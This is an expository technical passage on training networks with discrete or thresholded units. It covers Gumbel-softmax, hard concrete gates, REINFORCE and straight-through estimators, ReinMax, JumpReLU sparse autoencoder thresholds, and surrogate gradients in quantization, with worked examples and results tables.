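Some networks draw a category at random in the forward pass, for instance when they compress an image into a code of discrete symbols. Earlier layers compute the probabilities π₁, …, πₖ, and the derivative of the drawn category in those probabilities is zero or undefined. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently arrived at the same relaxation. It takes three steps:

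1. For each category, draw a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Then −log(Uᵢ)/πᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate πᵢ, and category i comes first with probability πᵢ.
2. Take the negative logarithm of each waiting time, which makes the shortest one the largest number. The result is log πᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ) is Gumbel noise. The argmax of these sums is an exact random draw from the categories.
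3. Replace the argmax with a softmax: yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The randomness now enters as a fixed input, and backpropagation can pass through the softmax to the probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three uniform numbers are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The sums in step 2 are −0.88, −0.53 and −1.24, so the hard draw is category 2. The soft draw is (0.32, 0.45, 0.22) at temperature 1 and (0.03, 0.97, 0.001) at temperature 0.1. The blog post *Tutorial* (2016) describes the code for the whole method as adding noise to the logits (here the log probabilities), dividing the sums by the temperature and taking a softmax.

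With two categories, the difference between the two Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution, so the soft draw becomes σ((φ + L)/τ), where φ is the log-odds of drawing a 1 and L = log U − log(1 − U) is logistic noise. This is the relaxed threshold with noise added to its input.

With noise, the gradient at low temperature no longer vanishes on average, but it varies widely from draw to draw. At τ = 0.01 and even odds, fewer than one draw in a hundred falls where the slope is at least half its peak of 25, and nearly all the others have almost no slope. Jang and colleagues describe a tradeoff between nearly hard samples with high gradient variance and smoother samples with low gradient variance. Maddison and colleagues add that the gradient is unbiased for the relaxed model but biased for the discrete one.

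High temperatures also make it easier to encode extra information in a soft draw. A hard choice among n categories carries at most log₂(n) bits, but a soft draw is a list of real numbers, and Maddison and colleagues warn that it can carry much more. Soft draws that cluster around an intermediate value would make this encoding easy, but they never do so at temperatures up to 1/(n − 1). This limit proved too strict in practice, since the best temperature for eight categories was 2/3, well above the limit of 1/7.

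Some uses need a discrete category in the forward pass, such as when an agent must pick one action. For these, Jang and colleagues propose a straight-through variant that outputs the hard draw but uses the gradient of the soft one. They tested both versions on MNIST digits, in a network that predicts the lower half of a digit from the upper half and in an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it. The figures are test losses, so lower is better, and all models used hard draws in testing.

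| Method | Half digit, binary units | Half digit, 10-way units | Autoencoder, binary | Autoencoder, 10-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 58.5 | 59.0 | 105.0 | 101.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.3 | 59.7 | 111.5 | 107.8 |
| Straight-through on the probabilities | 58.9 | 61.8 | 116.0 | 110.9 |
| MuProp (variance-reduced estimator) | 58.9 | 63.0 | 109.7 | 107.0 |

The fully soft version had the best result in every column, even though testing went back to hard draws. Its margin on binary half digits is small, and the table doesn't include the spread across runs, but the autoencoder results are clear. The hard forward pass made results there more than six points worse, and MuProp did better than the straight-through variant on both autoencoders.

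Maddison and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared the relaxation with stronger unbiased estimators. On MNIST density estimation with one layer of hidden units and one sample per image, the relaxation scored 107.3 against 104.4 in a linear model, and 92.1 against 93.8 in a nonlinear one. They also advise against relaxation when a model has few enough categories to sum over exactly.

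### Hard concrete gates reach exact zero

None of these soft gates ever closes completely. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, wanted gates that do, so that a network could drop units during training. They also wanted to penalize the number of active parameters, a count that changes in jumps and so has no useful derivative. Their hard concrete gate starts from the two-category soft draw and adds a stretch and a clip:

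s = σ((φ + L)/τ), then g = clip(1.2s − 0.1, 0, 1).

The stretch extends the range of s from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), and the clip then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The gate is therefore exactly 0 when s, before stretching, is at most 1/12, and exactly 1 when it is at least 11/12.

The noise makes the count trainable. Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, spell out the calculation. The gate is open when s > 1/12, which means (φ + L)/τ > −log 11, or L > −φ − τ log 11. Since L follows a logistic distribution, this happens with probability

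P(g ≠ 0) = σ(φ + τ log 11) = σ(φ + 1.5986) at the usual τ = 2/3.

At φ = 0 the gate is open in 83% of draws, at φ = −3 in 20% and at φ = −5 in 3%. The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of open gates, which is a smooth function of every φ. A penalty of λ times this sum pushes all the gates towards closing, including those shut in the current draw. The task loss gives a shut gate no gradient, but at φ = −3 the gate still opens in one draw out of five, and its usefulness can then affect training. After training, the noise is removed and the gate is clip(1.2σ(φ) − 0.1, 0, 1), which is always closed if φ is below −2.4.

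Louizos and colleagues shrank a small MNIST network from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 units, with a test error of 1.8%. On CIFAR-10, a large image network with these gates had an error of 3.83%, against 3.89% for the same network with dropout, a difference too small to show which is better. They estimated the computation saved in expected arithmetic operations, not running time.

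Irureta and colleagues apply the same gates to mixture-of-experts language models, where each layer has many parallel subnetworks (experts) and sends each token to a few of them. Each expert has a gate that learns whether to keep it, and a penalty pushes the expected number of open gates towards a budget. On the model OLMoE, the penalty raised mean accuracy from 37.2% to 38.9% when the method removed three quarters of the experts, but lowered it from 59.0% to 57.1% when it removed one quarter. The researchers suspect that the initial ranking of experts was already good enough for light pruning. Even if the expected number of open gates meets the budget, the final model may have too many or too few experts. The last 360 of the 900 training steps therefore keep exactly the budgeted number and pass gradients to the gates with a straight-through estimator.

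The stretched sigmoid is also useful without noise. *Up or Down?* (2020) presents AdaRound, a method that learns whether to round each weight of a trained network up or down. A plain sigmoid's slope approaches zero as its output nears 0 or 1, but the stretched curve still has a slope of 0.09 when it reaches either end, so training can move a value all the way there. A penalty on intermediate values pushes each one to 0 or 1. With 4-bit weights, the image network ResNet-18 had 24.0% accuracy under ordinary rounding, 66.6% when the STE learned the rounding and 68.6% with AdaRound, against 69.7% at full precision. *Up or Down?* attributes the STE's lower accuracy to its biased gradients, but the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the STE run also lacked the penalty and could move weights by more than one level. With the same penalty, the stretched sigmoid was only 0.3 points more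 accurate than a plain one.

### A gate at 0.01 is not closed

Suppose a soft gate multiplies a block's output by 0.01. The computer still has to evaluate the block, as with any sigmoid gate, so the gate saves no computation. The block's information also still gets through, because a later layer with weights 100 times larger recovers the full signal. Training can find such weights, since the loss depends only on the final output. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) gives an example of a model depending on signals that soft gates had scaled down. A language model trained with soft attention gates did far worse under hard masks than one trained without gates.

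Dam and Gopalakrishnan (*Closed Gates Leak*, 2026) measured such a leak in language models that use soft gates permanently. The gate is often the SiLU, x · σ(x), another smooth approximation of the ReLU. For negative inputs, where a ReLU would give 0, the SiLU falls as low as −0.28. A neuron with a closed gate therefore still passes on a small negative multiple of its other input.

In many language models, each layer's output partly cancels that of the layer before. Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced most of this effect to the small values from closed gates, which add up. When they set these values to exactly zero in one layer, the cosine between the two layers' outputs (−1 for opposite directions, 0 for unrelated ones) went from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to +0.03 in another. Some researchers had previously interpreted the cancellation as the later layer rejecting wrong proposals.

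*SATFormer* (2026) uses a ReLU gate, which can close completely, to control how much each attention head reuses first-layer information for each token. Many of its gates in early layers are at or near zero. A gate at exactly zero also blocks the gradient through its connection, so the first layer learns through these connections only from the tokens and heads whose gates are open.

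## When a surrogate gives the true gradient of an averaged loss

With a hard threshold, a tiny change in the cut-off almost never changes the loss on a single example. But the goal of training is to lower the average loss over all possible inputs, and that average usually has a slope. Take a unit h = H(x − c) with cut-off c and inputs x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target t is 1 when x is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is ½(h − t)². The loss is ½ for inputs between c and 0.6 and 0 for all others, so the average loss is ½|c − 0.6|. At c = 0.5 the slope of this average is −0.5, so gradient descent on it would raise c towards 0.6.

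The slope comes from the examples at the cut-off. Raising c by a small δ switches the unit off for inputs between c and c + δ. These make up a share p(c) · δ of all inputs, where p is the probability density of x, which measures how tightly the inputs crowd around each value. The slope is therefore

d(average loss)/dc = p(c) · (loss with the unit off − loss with it on, averaged over inputs at c).

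In the example, the density is 1, and switching the unit off for an input at 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, so the gradient is −0.5.

This is the slope of the loss averaged over the distribution the examples come from. The average loss over 1,000 training examples is a staircase with up to 1,000 small steps, so backpropagation still returns zero. The slope therefore has to be estimated, and some surrogate derivatives do that.

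### Noise turns a threshold into a sigmoid

Averaging over random noise can smooth a threshold in the same way as averaging over varied data. A unit with noise Z added to its input a outputs H(a + Z), which is 1 when Z is above −a. If the noise is symmetric around zero, this happens with probability F(a), where F is the noise's cumulative distribution function, the probability that Z is below a given value. The average output is therefore also F(a). For standard logistic noise, F is the sigmoid σ, so a sigmoid is the average output of a hard threshold with logistic noise on its input. Noise with a spread β times smaller gives σ(βa), a sigmoid of sharpness β.

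The derivative of F is the density of the noise, and several common surrogate derivatives are densities of this kind. Logistic noise gives the sigmoid derivative, triangular noise gives the triangle, and uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives half the cut-off identity. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* therefore interprets a surrogate gradient in a noise-free network as an estimate of the true gradient in a matching noisy network.

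The plain identity needs a different justification, because its constant derivative of 1 has infinite area under it, while a density has area 1. One justification is the convex loss that Ying found for one regime of a two-layer network, max(0, −y u · x), where y is the correct class (+1 or −1) and the vector u stands for the whole first layer. This loss is zero for examples on the correct side and grows with distance on the wrong side. If a clear margin separates the classes, the expected error after one pass through n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

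A relaxation computes the loss of the average output, whereas averaging over noise gives the average of the losses. In the one-weight model with a target of 0.3, the loss is 0.045 with the unit off and 0.245 with it on. If the unit is on with probability p, the average loss is 0.045 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. The relaxed loss is ½(p − 0.3)², which is lowest at p = 0.3. The two have the same gradient at every p only if the loss is linear in the unit's output.

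### An unbiased estimate from the loss alone

Let a random binary unit output h = 1 with probability p = σ(a) and 0 otherwise. Write L₁ and L₀ for the loss with the unit on and off. The average loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀, and since the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), its derivative in a is

p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀).

A forward pass reveals only one of the two losses, because the unit is either on or off. Nevertheless, the quantity (h − p)L, where L is the loss that occurred, has the right average. With probability p the unit is on and the estimate is (1 − p)L₁. With probability 1 − p it is off and the estimate is −pL₀. The average is

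p(1 − p)L₁ − (1 − p)pL₀ = p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀).

Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds inside a larger network with other sources of noise, and they identify the estimator as a special case of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The estimator uses only the value of the loss, so the rest of the network may contain other jumps.

This estimator has high variance. Suppose p = 0.5, L₁ = 1.9 and L₀ = 2.1. The true gradient is −0.05, but each sample gives an estimate of either 0.95 or −1.05, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 400 samples reduces the standard error to 0.05, which is still as large as the gradient itself.

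Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without adding bias, because h − p averages to zero. *Hide-and-Seek* (2020) gives the baseline with the lowest variance, which is the average of (h − p)²L divided by the average of (h − p)². In this example that baseline is 2.0, and with it every draw gives a gradient estimate of exactly −0.05.

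A baseline cannot remove the noise from other units. Suppose a network has 1,000 such units, and each one changes the loss by 0.2 independently of the rest. Together they give the loss a standard deviation of about 3.2. Even with the best constant baseline, the estimate for any one unit has a standard deviation of 1.6, while the gradient is 0.05. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes about 1,000 samples, the same as the number of units.

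Shekhovtsov and colleagues ran into this problem on CIFAR-10, where REINFORCE diverged unless the learning rate was so small that training made no visible progress. Input-dependent baselines allowed some progress, but still only with a very small learning rate. Other unbiased estimators have lower variance but require extra passes through the network for every layer, so their computation grows with the square of the depth.

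Unbiased estimators can still outperform biased ones. *MuProp* (2015) uses a linear approximation of the loss as the baseline and adds back the approximation's gradient, which keeps the estimate unbiased. It did significantly better than the straight-through estimator (STE) on some tasks, and it also did better on the MNIST autoencoders of Jang and colleagues. But when Shekhovtsov and colleagues tried MuProp in a deep network, they found its variance too high for practical use, and *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators* (Shekhovtsov, 2021) likewise calls unbiased estimators impractical in deep networks. The number of random units may explain much of the disagreement, since each one adds noise to the loss.

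### Straight-through as a linear approximation

REINFORCE ignores something that backpropagation computes cheaply, the slope of the loss in the unit's output, L′(h). If the loss is close to a straight line between 0 and 1, this slope is close to L₁ − L₀. Putting it into the exact gradient gives

p(1 − p) · L′(h),

which is Hinton's version of the STE, with the sigmoid's derivative in the backward pass. The same reasoning works for a random choice among many categories. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) writes the exact gradient as a sum over pairs of categories, each weighted by the difference between their losses. Replacing every difference with a slope gives the average of the straight-through estimate.

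For deep networks, the derivation by Shekhovtsov and colleagues has three steps:

1. For each unit, compare the sampled state with the state in which that unit alone is flipped. Summing over both states exactly removes this part of the randomness.
2. A flip changes the probabilities of all units in the next layer at once. Replace the joint change with the sum of the individual changes, and repeat this up to the output.
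3. Replace each change in probability with the slope of F times the connecting weight, and the change in the loss with the loss's slope.

Step 3 gives a straight-through estimator whose surrogate derivative is the density of the noise. Stopping after step 2 gives a more accurate method called path sample-analytic (PSA). In a small network, PSA estimates from one sample had no larger error than estimates from 1,000 samples with ARM, an advanced unbiased method.

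In a network with three layers of five units, the last step always made the STE less accurate than PSA. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers, where each unit has many inputs and flipping one input has little effect, the two methods trained about equally well.

Width does not remove the error entirely. *A Principled Bayesian Framework* proves that the STE is unbiased in a deep network under certain conditions. Two of the conditions are that each unit's probability of switching on is a sum of separate contributions from the units below, and that the loss is linear in the outputs. A sigmoid of a weighted sum does not satisfy the first condition, and the resulting bias compounds from layer to layer. But any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the bias is small when the input to each unit varies little compared with the width of the noise.

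Training can work against this condition. Shekhovtsov and colleagues prove that for every noisy network of their type, there is an effectively noise-free one with the same or lower average loss. Training may therefore enlarge the weights until the noise has little effect, and they point out that the linear approximations are less accurate in that case.

### Correcting for a curved loss

The difference L₁ − L₀ is the integral of the slope L′ from 0 to 1. The STE estimates this integral from the slope at the sampled end. Averaging the slopes at both ends is more accurate, and it is exact for a quadratic loss. For example, with a target of 0.3, the slopes are −0.3 and 0.7, and their average is 0.2, which equals L₁ − L₀.

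*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds this correction into an estimator called ReinMax. A single sample gives the slope at only one end, so ReinMax multiplies the slope by a larger factor when the sample is less likely. For a binary unit, the estimate is L′(1) · (1 − p)/2 when h = 1 and L′(0) · p/2 when h = 0.

Suppose the unit with target 0.3 is on in 5% of draws. The true gradient of the average loss is 0.0095, so the unit should switch on less often.

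| Estimator | Estimate when h = 1 | Estimate when h = 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.233 | −0.002 | 0.0095 | 0.051 |
| STE with sigmoid derivative | 0.033 | −0.014 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| ReinMax | 0.333 | −0.008 | 0.0095 | 0.074 |

The STE has the least scatter, but its average has the wrong sign, while ReinMax gets the average right with about seven times the scatter. REINFORCE looks good here only because the loss is small and no other unit adds noise to it. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the same tradeoff of lower bias for higher variance and proposes versions of ReinMax with less variance.

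Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, look for the best tradeoff. They define a family of estimators by two axioms: the estimate for a sum of two losses must equal the sum of the two estimates, and the estimator must be unbiased for every linear loss. The family includes the STE and ReinMax, and they prove that ReinMax is identical to another published estimator, ZGR.

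The paper derives formulas for two minimum-variance estimators in this family. The hard one has the smallest variance, by an approximate measure, among those that are also unbiased for quadratic losses. The soft one allows some bias on quadratic losses but penalizes it, and changing the weight of the penalty moves it between the STE and the hard version. For a binary unit, ReinMax is the only estimator that meets the hard version's conditions, so the hard estimator can differ from ReinMax only for variables with three or more values.

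Hooper and Shekhovtsov report a better tradeoff than existing estimators on synthetic problems and better training of variational autoencoders, whose codes are random. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026), which proposes a competing method, states that the minimum-variance estimator does not consistently outperform ReinMax in practice.

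Their own measurements are more favourable to it. He and Wu prove that for a numerical variable with finitely many values, their second-order estimator coincides with the hard minimum-variance one. They tested it on MNIST autoencoders whose code variables take whole-number values from 0 to 8. The scores are values of the training objective, and higher is better:

| Code variables | Second-order minimum-variance estimator | ReinMax |
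|---|---|---|
| 2 | −174.5 | −179.7 |
| 16 | −123.4 | −125.6 |
| 128 | −118.7 | −121.5 |

The standard deviation across five runs was below 0.7 everywhere, so the differences are clear, though they come from one dataset. Hooper and Shekhovtsov's released code is slow. It handles the variable as a list of categories, and with about a thousand possible values it took 38 times as long as He and Wu's formula for the same estimator.

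No refinement of this kind can be exact for every loss, as He and Wu prove for discrete variables in general. A binary unit h with the loss 3h² − 2h³ shows why. The loss rises from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on, but its slope is zero at both h = 0 and h = 1, so any estimator that multiplies the slope at the sampled value by some factor returns zero.

Making the estimator exact for more complicated losses can also increase the variance. For a Poisson variable (a random count) with an average of 0.01, the variance of He and Wu's multiplying factor is 0.0025 if the estimator is exact for losses up to quadratic, and about 1.06 if it is exact up to fourth powers. Evaluating the loss more often is another way to reduce the bias. In *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, Yang and Aamodt (2025) combine the STE with gradient estimates made from loss values alone.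 These estimates are unbiased but can take a lot of computation.

### Learning the cut-offs of a sparse autoencoder

Averaging over the data can smooth a threshold without added noise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used this fact to train sparse autoencoders, which approximate a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts that a model represents.

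For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a number zᵢ for each feature i, called its pre-activation. A plain ReLU keeps every positive value, including small ones that occur when the feature is not really present. Shifting all the values down removes these false positives, but it also makes the real ones too small. The JumpReLU avoids this with a separate learned threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ = zᵢ · H(zᵢ − θᵢ).

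The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of fᵢ · dᵢ over all features plus a constant, where dᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active features:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ H(zᵢ − θᵢ).

Earlier designs often penalized the sum of the feature values instead of their number. The sum has a useful gradient, but penalizing it also lowers the values of real features. In the JumpReLU loss, the threshold θᵢ appears only inside hard steps, so it gets no gradient.

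Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore define two surrogate derivatives with respect to the threshold. Inside a window of width ε centred on θ, they are

−θ/ε for the JumpReLU, and −1/ε for the step in the penalty.

Both are zero outside the window. The paper calls them straight-through estimators, although neither is the identity. The step passes no gradient to z, so the penalty trains only the thresholds, and the other weights are trained only by the reconstruction error.

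The true gradient of the average loss follows from the same reasoning as for the single unit with cut-off c. Raising θᵢ slightly switches the feature off on examples whose pre-activation is right at the threshold. This removes θᵢdᵢ from their reconstruction and saves a penalty of λ. The result is

dE[L]/dθᵢ = pᵢ(θᵢ) · (E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ), with Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂).

E is the average over the data, pᵢ is the density of the pre-activation, and the average of Iᵢ is the increase in squared error from losing the feature. The threshold rises as long as a feature that barely passes it reduces the squared error by less than λ.

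Almost no example in a batch has a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so neither the density nor the average there can be read off directly. Statisticians handle this with kernel density estimation, which uses the examples near a point to estimate the density at the point. With N examples in the batch, the estimate of the gradient is

(1/(Nε)) · Σ (Iᵢ − λ), summed over the examples inside the window.

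The proof ends by substituting the surrogate derivatives into the chain rule. Each example inside the window contributes (Iᵢ − λ)/ε and every other example contributes zero, so the batch average is exactly this formula. Although the surrogate is a made-up derivative of the loss on one example, its average over a batch is a standard statistical estimate of a real gradient.

The curvature of the squared error has little effect here. Iᵢ underestimates the increase in error by θᵢ² when the feature is on and overestimates it by the same amount when the feature is off. A narrow window centred on the threshold contains nearly equal numbers of both cases, so the two discrepancies cancel, just as averaging the slopes at both ends corrects the STE for a quadratic loss.

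### Wide windows add bias and narrow ones add noise

The table shows the effect of window width for the unit from the start of the section, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correct cut-off of 0.6. Each batch has 1,000 samples. The true gradient with respect to c is −0.5 at both positions, and the ± figures are standard deviations across batches.

| Window width | Samples in the window | Estimate at c = 0.5 | Estimate at c = 0.58 |
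|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100 | −0.5 ± 0.07 | −0.2 ± 0.04 |
| 0.001 | about 1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

With the narrow window, 37% of batches have no sample inside it and so give no gradient. The wide window gives a steady estimate, but at c = 0.58 it extends past 0.6 and includes inputs for which the unit should be on. These inputs shrink the estimate to less than half the true gradient. In this symmetric case, the estimate still reaches zero at the correct cut-off.

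Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several widths and settled on ε = 0.001, with 4,096 examples per batch and activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. The expected number of examples in the window per batch is then about four times the density at the threshold. That density is probably well above 1, because a vector of length 1 with thousands of entries tends to have a small component in any one direction. They found that the same width worked across models and layers, and that replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or bell-shaped one made little difference. They suspect that the statistical literature on kernel density estimation offers more principled ways to choose the width.

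In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on 8 billion tokens. They replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its loss increased. At the same number of active features, JumpReLU autoencoders did consistently better than gated ones, which have a separate on/off gate for each feature, and at least as well as TopK ones, which keep only the K largest values. Five human raters judged 405 features and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The researchers call the method a mild improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient estimate, since the designs also have different training losses.

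The method has changed little since then. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on medical text with the same surrogate derivatives and the same width of 0.001. Its penalty grows with the square of the gap between the number of active features and a target, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried. When too few features are active, this penalty lowers the thresholds instead of raising them. The batches had 2,048 tokens, half as many as in the original work. At the same density, each window therefore contains half as many examples, which makes the gradient estimates noisier.

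## Whether the shape of the surrogate derivative matters

For the cut-offs of sparse autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a triangular or bell-shaped window worked about as well as a rectangular one. Researchers who train networks with rounded weights have mostly expected shape to matter more. They have proposed many surrogate derivatives that are more elaborate than the straight-through estimator (STE), and they often justify them with this argument:

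1. The STE treats the rounding staircase as a straight line. A surrogate based on a curve closer to the staircase has a smaller "gradient error".
2. A smaller gradient error leads to better training.
3. Elaborate surrogates therefore train better networks than the STE.

In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) describe 15 surrogate derivatives and conclude that the worry about gradient error is unfounded, at least for weights. In *StableQAT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this argument to support a new surrogate for language models with 2- to 4-bit weights.

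### A closer curve can have a worse gradient

"Gradient error" usually means the distance between the staircase and the curve whose derivative serves as the surrogate, not the distance between their derivatives. The staircase's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so if the error were measured between derivatives, the best surrogate would be zero, which trains nothing. Under the usual definition, the first premise is true because the identity differs from rounding by up to ½, while a steep staircase of sigmoids differs noticeably from rounding only near the jumps.

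The second premise fails at the extreme, because a curve that is too sharp brings back the vanishing gradient. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for the tanh staircase of *Differentiable Soft Quantization* (DSQ). As the curve approaches the hard staircase, its derivative still averages 1, but the derivative's variance grows without limit. Supporters of elaborate surrogates therefore need the weaker premise that a moderately close curve trains better than a straight line.

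StableQAT's own surrogate takes three steps to construct:

1. Rotate the graph of the staircase by 45 degrees, which turns it into a regular zigzag.
2. Approximate the zigzag with a single sine wave of amplitude A.
3. Rotate back and take the slope of the resulting curve.

If r is the distance from the input to the nearest whole number, the slope is

g = (1 − b cos πr)/(1 + b cos πr), with b = √2 · π · A.

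At A = 0 this is the STE. At the default A = 0.21, the slope is 1 at the rounding boundaries and 0.03 at whole numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that the best-fitting sine wave matches the zigzag more closely than the STE's straight line does. But they don't train with that wave, whose amplitude of about 0.29 makes the slope at whole numbers negative. They chose 0.21 to avoid a range around 0.225, where the slope at whole numbers reaches zero and performance drops sharply. So even in their own experiments, a closer fit does not reliably improve training.

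### For a rounded weight, the surrogate sets the speed

In quantization-aware training, each weight has a full-precision copy, the latent weight w, which receives the updates while the forward pass uses its rounded value. With a surrogate derivative g(w), plain gradient descent is

w ← w − η · G · g(w),

where G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded weight. G depends only on the rounded weights of the network, so nothing in the forward pass changes until some latent weight crosses a rounding boundary. Between boundaries, g only determines how fast the latent weight moves.

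Schoenbauer and colleagues use this to translate one surrogate into another. Let a rounding bin (the range of values that round to the same level) have width Δ and run from w₋ to w₊. They define a factor α and a map M:

α = Δ / ∫ ds/g(s), integrated from w₋ to w₊,

M(w) = w_b + α ∫ ds/g(s), integrated from w_b to w,

where w_b is any boundary. The integral of 1/g is the time a weight needs to cover a stretch of the bin under a constant push. M(w) is the position from which a weight moving at constant speed, as it does with the STE, would reach the boundary at the same moment. Every boundary maps to itself.

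Suppose a bin has width 1, and the surrogate is 2 within 0.25 of either boundary and 0.5 in between. The theorem assumes a curve without jumps, but this example keeps the arithmetic simple. The integral of 1/g over the bin is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so α = 0.8. With G = −1 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that starts at 0.25 needs 100 updates to cross the middle half and 12.5 to cross the last quarter, for a total of 112.5. The map sends its starting point to 0.1. With the STE and a learning rate of 0.008, a weight at 0.1 has to travel 0.9, which also takes 112.5 updates.

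The general proof uses the same idea. The slope of M is α/g(w), so an update of −ηGg(w) changes M(w) by about −αηG, which is an STE update with learning rate αη. The approximation error is proportional to η², which is small compared with the update itself. As long as the two networks' weights stay in the same bins, they have the same rounded weights and therefore the same G at the next update.

With plain gradient descent, the STE can thus imitate another surrogate if the learning rate changes from η to αη and each starting weight from w to M(w). With the Adam optimizer, neither change is necessary. Adam divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If the latent weight moves slowly, g is nearly the same in all the recent gradients and cancels in this ratio. Schoenbauer and colleagues also use the result to argue that, under gradient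 descent, sharpening a tanh surrogate for binary weights during training has much the same effect as ordinary learning-rate decay.

The theorems bound how far the two networks can drift apart in one update, but not over a whole training run. Once a single weight rounds differently, all the gradients can differ slightly, and the difference can grow. According to the paper, this risk is higher in larger networks, but any small change of settings has the same effect.

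### The two trainings compared

Schoenbauer and colleagues tested the prediction with 2-bit weights on a small MNIST network and on ResNet-50, a large image network trained on ImageNet. The custom surrogate was a tanh curve in each bin. They counted how many rounded weights matched at the end of training. For scale, they also compared the custom surrogate with itself at a 1% higher learning rate.

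| | MNIST, gradient descent | MNIST, Adam | ResNet-50, gradient descent | ResNet-50, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rounded weights, custom and converted STE | 98.3% | 94.4% | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| Same rounded weights, custom and custom with 1% higher learning rate | 98.7% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Same rounded weights, custom and unconverted STE | 96.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| Validation accuracy, custom | 97.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
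| Validation accuracy, converted STE | 97.1% | 97.7% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

Adam needs no conversion, so its columns have no separate entry for an unconverted STE. On MNIST the networks ended up nearly identical. On ResNet-50 almost a third of the weights differed, even though the two runs shared the first 10 of their 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The unconverted STE agreed with the custom surrogate almost as often as the converted one did, so the conversion added little there. The ResNet-50 weights are therefore weak evidence that training follows the same path. The accuracies are better evidence that the custom surrogate brings no benefit, because the STE was slightly more accurate with both optimizers. But each accuracy comes from a single run, and a lead of about one point could be chance.

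The proof requires that the surrogate be the same in every bin, that its derivative stay above some positive number, and that the rounding apply to weights. Most published surrogates for weights with more than one bit meet the first condition. The second excludes surrogates such as the cut-off identity, with which a latent weight outside the band stops moving. For these surrogates, Schoenbauer and colleagues use the cut-off identity itself as the simple substitute, moving its edges by M if necessary.

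If so many surrogates are equivalent, the improvements that papers report for them must have other causes. The researchers suggest several. Most of those papers also changed other parts of the training. A new surrogate may have had the same effect as a better learning rate or better starting weights, or the gain may have come from rounded activations, which the theorem does not cover.

### Thresholded activations are different

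A latent weight is a stored number that moves a little at each update, whereas the input to a threshold unit is computed separately for each training example. The surrogate derivative at the unit therefore differs between examples, and it determines how much each one contributes to the update.

The shape of the surrogate derivative can change the sign of a weight's update, and no choice of learning rate can compensate for that. Suppose a unit's input is 0.1 on one example and 3 on another, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the unit's output are +1 and −2, and a weight receives an input of 1 on both examples. The identity gives the weight a gradient of 1 − 2 = −1, so the weight rises. The triangle surrogate is 0.9 at 0.1 and zero at 3, so the gradient is +0.9 and the weight falls.

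Yin and colleagues analyzed such a case. Their network applies one weight vector w to several patches of the input, passes each result through a threshold, and adds the outputs with trainable weights v. The labels come from a network of the same form with weights w* and v*, where w* has length 1. For Gaussian inputs, the identity surrogate gives w the average gradient

(1/√(2π)) · (‖v‖² · w/‖w‖ − (v · v*) · w*).

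The identity's gradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient of the average loss wherever the true gradient exists and v · v* is not zero. This is usually a good sign, and the inner product is twice as large as with the ReLU derivative. But the identity still fails near a poor local minimum where w points in the opposite direction to w*. As training approaches that minimum, the true gradient with respect to v and the inner product both shrink to zero, but the identity's gradient does not, so the updates stay large and the loss starts to rise. The gradients from the ReLU and clipped ReLU derivatives do vanish there, which avoids the problem.

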